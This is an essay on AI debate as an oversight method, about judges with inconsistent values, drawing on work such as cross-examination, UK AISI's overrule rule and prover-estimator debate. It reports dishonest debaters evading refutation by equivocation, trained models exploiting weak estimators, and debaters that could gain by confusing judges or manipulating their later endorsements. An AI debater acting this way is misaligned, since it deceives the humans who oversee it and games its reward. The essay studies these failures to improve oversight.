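Under the single-flaw rule, the debaters for X and Y can each win by pointing out a real conflict behind the other's case. If the judge instead compared the flaws on both sides, neither debater would lose just because its case has a flaw. But each would have to answer more of its opponent's points, so the debate would lose much of the brevity that the single-flaw rule was meant to provide.

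The judge also has to compare flaws after hearing only some of them. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) studies how well a listener can do this. In its model, five equally important considerations each favour one of two options, and the listener wants the option that most of them favour. Both debaters know all five and cannot lie, but the listener has time for only two arguments in total. The table shows how many of the 32 possible combinations of considerations lead to a mistake under the best rule for each format.

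| Format | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One debater gives an argument and the other replies | 3 |

The listener makes 10 mistakes under a rule that lets one debater win by showing any two considerations in its favour. Under the best rules, the listener makes fewer mistakes by also taking into account what a debater leaves out. In the best rule for taking turns, if the first debater uses consideration 1, the second can win only by replying with consideration 2. If it doesn't, the listener can infer that consideration 2 also favours the first debater. The simultaneous format treats the debaters most equally, but in this model it does worst and gives the listener less information.

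People already seem to expect a reply to use a case similar to the one it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine that an opponent had shown that education in Bangkok was getting worse. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, the closest to Bangkok, although nothing in the question made nearby cities more relevant. Similarly, if X's debater answers a story about a hospital patient with one about a miner, the judge may suspect that the debater knows of no hospital case on its side. This inference is reasonable only if the debater knows the judge's past decisions well.

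Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a format in which the listener makes no mistakes. The first debater lists three considerations that it says favour its option, and the second wins if it can show that one of them doesn't. The first debater can give a true list exactly when a majority of the considerations favour its option, and the listener has to check only the item that the second debater disputes.

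This applies the single-flaw rule to a factual claim about the balance of considerations. Y's debater might claim that three of the judge's five relevant past decisions favoured the greater number, and would lose if any of the three did not. The debaters would be arguing about what she decided, which has a correct answer. But this works only if all five decisions matter equally and everyone knows there are five.

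*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a trick a judge can use when there are too many considerations to list. For example, a politician asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has helped productivity. One has 32 historical examples on their side and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. So the politician announces an arbitrary preference in advance, say for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

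In a simple version, each economist gives one example, and the one whose example is higher in a random ranking published beforehand wins. The economist with 32 of the 40 examples then wins 80% of the time. Heckett and Conitzer show that much smaller errors are possible if the debaters know each other's examples and one side has many more than the other. They also prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

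The judge could rank her past decisions by drawing dates at random. But this would favor the side with more precedents, regardless of how much they matter. A debater with three minor precedents would beat one with two important ones 60% of the time. The judge would also have to commit to the rule in advance, and it is hard to imagine a person disregarding a decision about a patient because of its date.

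### Cross-examination

In OpenAI's debates over physics problems, dishonest debaters often evaded refutation by using a word in two senses. The researchers added cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no access to the later turns of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to suit them.

For example, a debater might falsely claim that there are five primes up to 10 by counting three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10", which counts 5 twice. Cross-examination makes the debater say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and either answer exposes a mistake.

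The same trick could work with the judge's principle P2, never abandon an identified person to fund prevention. X's debater might say that the judge did not abandon last year's patient, who had already received months of care, but would abandon the child by not paying for any. If abandoning someone means leaving them without treatment they need, she abandoned the patient too. If it means withdrawing care that has already started, she wouldn't be abandoning the child. If X's debater is asked to define "abandon" early on, it has to pick one meaning and accept what that implies for both cases.

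Cross-examination does not resolve a real conflict in the judge's values, and it could make an honest debater look dishonest. If someone asks one copy of the debater whether the judge believes in saving the greater number, and another copy whether she thinks the miner's rescue was right, both should say yes. An opponent could present these answers as a contradiction in the debater's case. Debaters would therefore need a way to report what the judge believes without endorsing it themselves.

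The method requires little work from the judge, who reads only the answers that a debater quotes. But developers have to save copies of the debaters and discourage trick questions that two honest copies might answer differently.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In 2025, UK AISI proposed a way to make debate less dependent on systematic human errors. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to defeat her argument, which depends on a person's answers to various smaller questions. The person gets at most a small fraction ε of questions wrong, but nobody knows which ones. If questions x come from a distribution μ, and H(x) is the person's answer, the assumption is

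Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.

Bob may choose any set of at most a fraction ε of all questions and replace the person's answers to them with anything he likes. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when her argument would hold despite errors on any such set.

The set could be far too large to write down. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob sees the main question, and asking Cliff about each smaller question as it comes up. Developers would reset Cliff each time and check a sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many.

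Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions about the judge's values and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice argues for Y, her case depends on the judge's support for P1, so Bob reverses that answer and wins. If she argues for X, he reverses the judge's answer about P2. But if she argues against Z, the renovation, Bob has to reverse every answer that counts against saving nobody, probably more than ten. The rule therefore protects conclusions with several independent supports and rejects those that depend on a single commitment, including some correct ones.

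The choice of question distribution matters because, as UK AISI points out, people might be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet but many of those that trained debaters put to them. This is a particular worry for selective exposure, because the debaters deliberately look for questions where the judge's values conflict.

A commenter asked how experiments could determine ε when there are no true answers to compare with. One suggestion was to have experts spend much longer on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then reduce it a little, which would base ε on keeping debate useful rather than on what is safe.

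The judge's inconsistencies give some information about ε. Dropping any one of P1, P2, C1 and C2 still leaves a contradiction, so if each of them is either true or false, she must be wrong about at least two, though this doesn't show which ones. If there are no moral facts, it is hard to say she has made any error, because she may be reporting her values accurately. One could count a commitment as an error if she would give it up on reflection, but which ones she gives up depends on how she reflects.

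The rule can still be useful even if developers don't treat these conflicts as errors. They could define ε as the share of the judge's commitments that a conclusion must be able to do without. They would then choose ε based on how cautious they want to be, and would not have to measure it experimentally.

### Allowing the answer "your values do not settle this"

The most direct remedy is to let a debater win by showing that the judge's values don't settle the choice between X and Y. Irving and colleagues describe how a debater could argue for ignorance about a game of Go that is too long for the debate. Alice claims that 100 moves won't decide the game, then plays it against Bob, who tries to win quickly while she tries to hold out. If the game is still going after 100 moves, she was right.

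The equivalent for values is for a debater to give, for each project, one acceptable position that favours it. The opponent can win by finding a contradiction in one of these positions. Irving and colleagues warn that developers can detect only some failures of this rule. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. But if a debater gave a definite answer when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out, developers might not notice.

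The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on a kind of debate that should give no answer when tiny changes in the probabilities would reverse the result. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol intended to avoid arguments with flaws that neither debater can find. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into smaller claims.
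2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice scores points by correctly predicting whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low. If she hides a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, Bob only has to assign some doubt to all her claims, and she won't know which of his probabilities to challenge.

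An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. This means that, for some fairly small number ρ, if each of her smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, her conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, whatever the size of ε. For example, if 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. A proof with 300 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 300, so a 1% chance of error in each step puts no limit on the chance that its conclusion is wrong.

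In this protocol, Alice always has to claim yes or no, even if she knows only unstable arguments. Bob can then beat her even when she is right, and the protocol rejects her argument. This is safe in the sense that it doesn't reward a false claim, but rejecting an argument for an answer doesn't show that the question is open. Developers can tell from Alice's average score whether training has worked, but not whether a particular question is open. They could perhaps treat a question as open if Alice loses whichever side she argues.

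A deeper problem is that the theorem only covers questions where there is a valid argument for the correct answer and none for the other. When the judge's values are inconsistent, there is a valid argument for Y that uses P1 and a valid argument for X that uses P2. The definition of stability also requires the smaller claims to have true answers, and there may be no true answer about which principle should give way.

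Charlie Steiner raised a related worry in a comment on a forum summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. If Bob predicts an inconsistent person's answers, his probabilities will contradict each other, and if he keeps his probabilities consistent, he will disagree with the person somewhere. Alice can score from either the contradiction or the disagreement.

Asking whether every acceptable position favours Y would avoid some of this, because that question has a correct answer even when her values conflict. But training may also be difficult. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained the protocol on reading-comprehension questions and found that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped conveying useful information. Their models had only a billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

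### A choice that holds under every frame

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give a simpler test for whether someone's choices settle a question. They count x as better than y for a person only if, roughly, she never chooses y when x is available. In a debate, the wording, order and choice of reminders would all be part of the frame in which the judge chooses.

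The judge funds Y when she hears only about the patient and X when she hears only about the miner, so neither project counts as better than the other. She never funds Z when X or Y is available, so both count as better than Z. The test gives the same result as looking for a determinate answer among the consistent parts of her values, but it requires only her choices, not a list of her commitments.

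Under weak assumptions, this relation contains no cycles. Suppose the judge who prefers Bali to Alaska, Crete to Bali and Alaska to Crete chooses Bali when she can see all three. Crete then no longer counts as better than Bali, because she chose Bali with Crete available. Bali is still better than Alaska, and Alaska is still better than Crete, so Bali is the only destination with nothing better than it. The test breaks the cycle by using her choice among all three, which a debate over two destinations would never elicit.

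"Never" is a demanding standard, however. A judge who prefers Bali to Alaska 90% of the time will sometimes pick Alaska, and then neither counts as better. One misleading debate in which she funds the renovation would also stop the test from rejecting it. Testing only a few frames, on the other hand, can make an inconsistent preference look settled. If she funds Y in 90% of possible debates, five debates chosen at random will all end in Y about 59% of the time. So developers still need rules about which debates count, and Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion leaves some comparisons open without further refinement.

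For the judge with money for one project, the system's answer could be that she should not fund the renovation, and that her values do not favour either the child or the prevention programme over the other. It could add that standing by last year's decision and giving up the miner's rescue favours prevention, while standing by the rescue and giving up last year's decision favours the child. The debaters would have saved her some work, but she would still choose between X and Y herself, knowing what each choice would commit her to.

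### When the decision cannot wait

If the money lapses on Friday and the debate hasn't produced an answer by then, the money will save nobody, which is the outcome the judge's values reject most clearly. A debate that can end without an answer therefore needs a default decision, and developers should choose it before they know which side it will help.

She could make the final choice, or flip a coin between X and Y. A coin is a poor way to decide whether a child gets treated, but it can't pick Z, and neither debater can influence it. If one project can start later with little loss, she might fund the more urgent one first. Waiting a month to think could be sensible if the child's condition is stable, but it would be indefensible if the child needs an operation tonight.

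A default also changes the debaters' incentives. Suppose each debater gets one point for a win and half a point for an open verdict. A debater that expects to win only 30% of the time would then score more, on average, if the question were left open. If the default is to fund Y, and developers reward each debater when its project gets the money, Y's debater gains as much from confusing the judge as from convincing her. It would help if a debater lost outright when it claimed that a question was open and its opponent showed that it wasn't.

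Even without an explicit default, doing nothing may have an advantage. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* analysed debates over several issues and found that arguments against an option affect the outcome more than arguments for it. Some arguments against both the status quo and a reform still led to the status quo. A judge who has heard good objections to both X and Y might likewise leave the money in the bank.

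### Asking the judge afterwards

Developers could also ask judges later whether they are glad they changed their minds. Michael (2024) proposed this kind of test in *Empirical Progress on Debate* for AI systems that help people work out what they want. The person should be able to look back, see that they were mistaken at first and say they now understand better what they wanted. This would identify a judge who funded Y in the heat of the debate and regretted it a week later.

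Michael accepted that someone could be manipulated into giving this endorsement. He hoped researchers could identify when people are wrong to give it and design the process to avoid those situations. That may be difficult because a judge's view of the evidence may have shifted to fit her verdict, as in the legal experiments by Simon and colleagues. She might well approve of the verdict whichever way the debate had pushed her. And if developers trained the debaters on later endorsements, the debaters would learn to elicit those too.

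As a check, developers could randomly assign similar judges to hear only arguments for X or only arguments for Y, and later ask those who changed their minds whether they endorse the change. If 85% of the people persuaded in each direction say yes, their endorsement can't show which change was an improvement. Showing them the other group's arguments before asking would be more informative. If most of those who had moved to X then reconsidered and most of those who had moved to Y did not, that would be some evidence for Y. This would take weeks for each question, so developers could probably use it only to audit a sample of debates.
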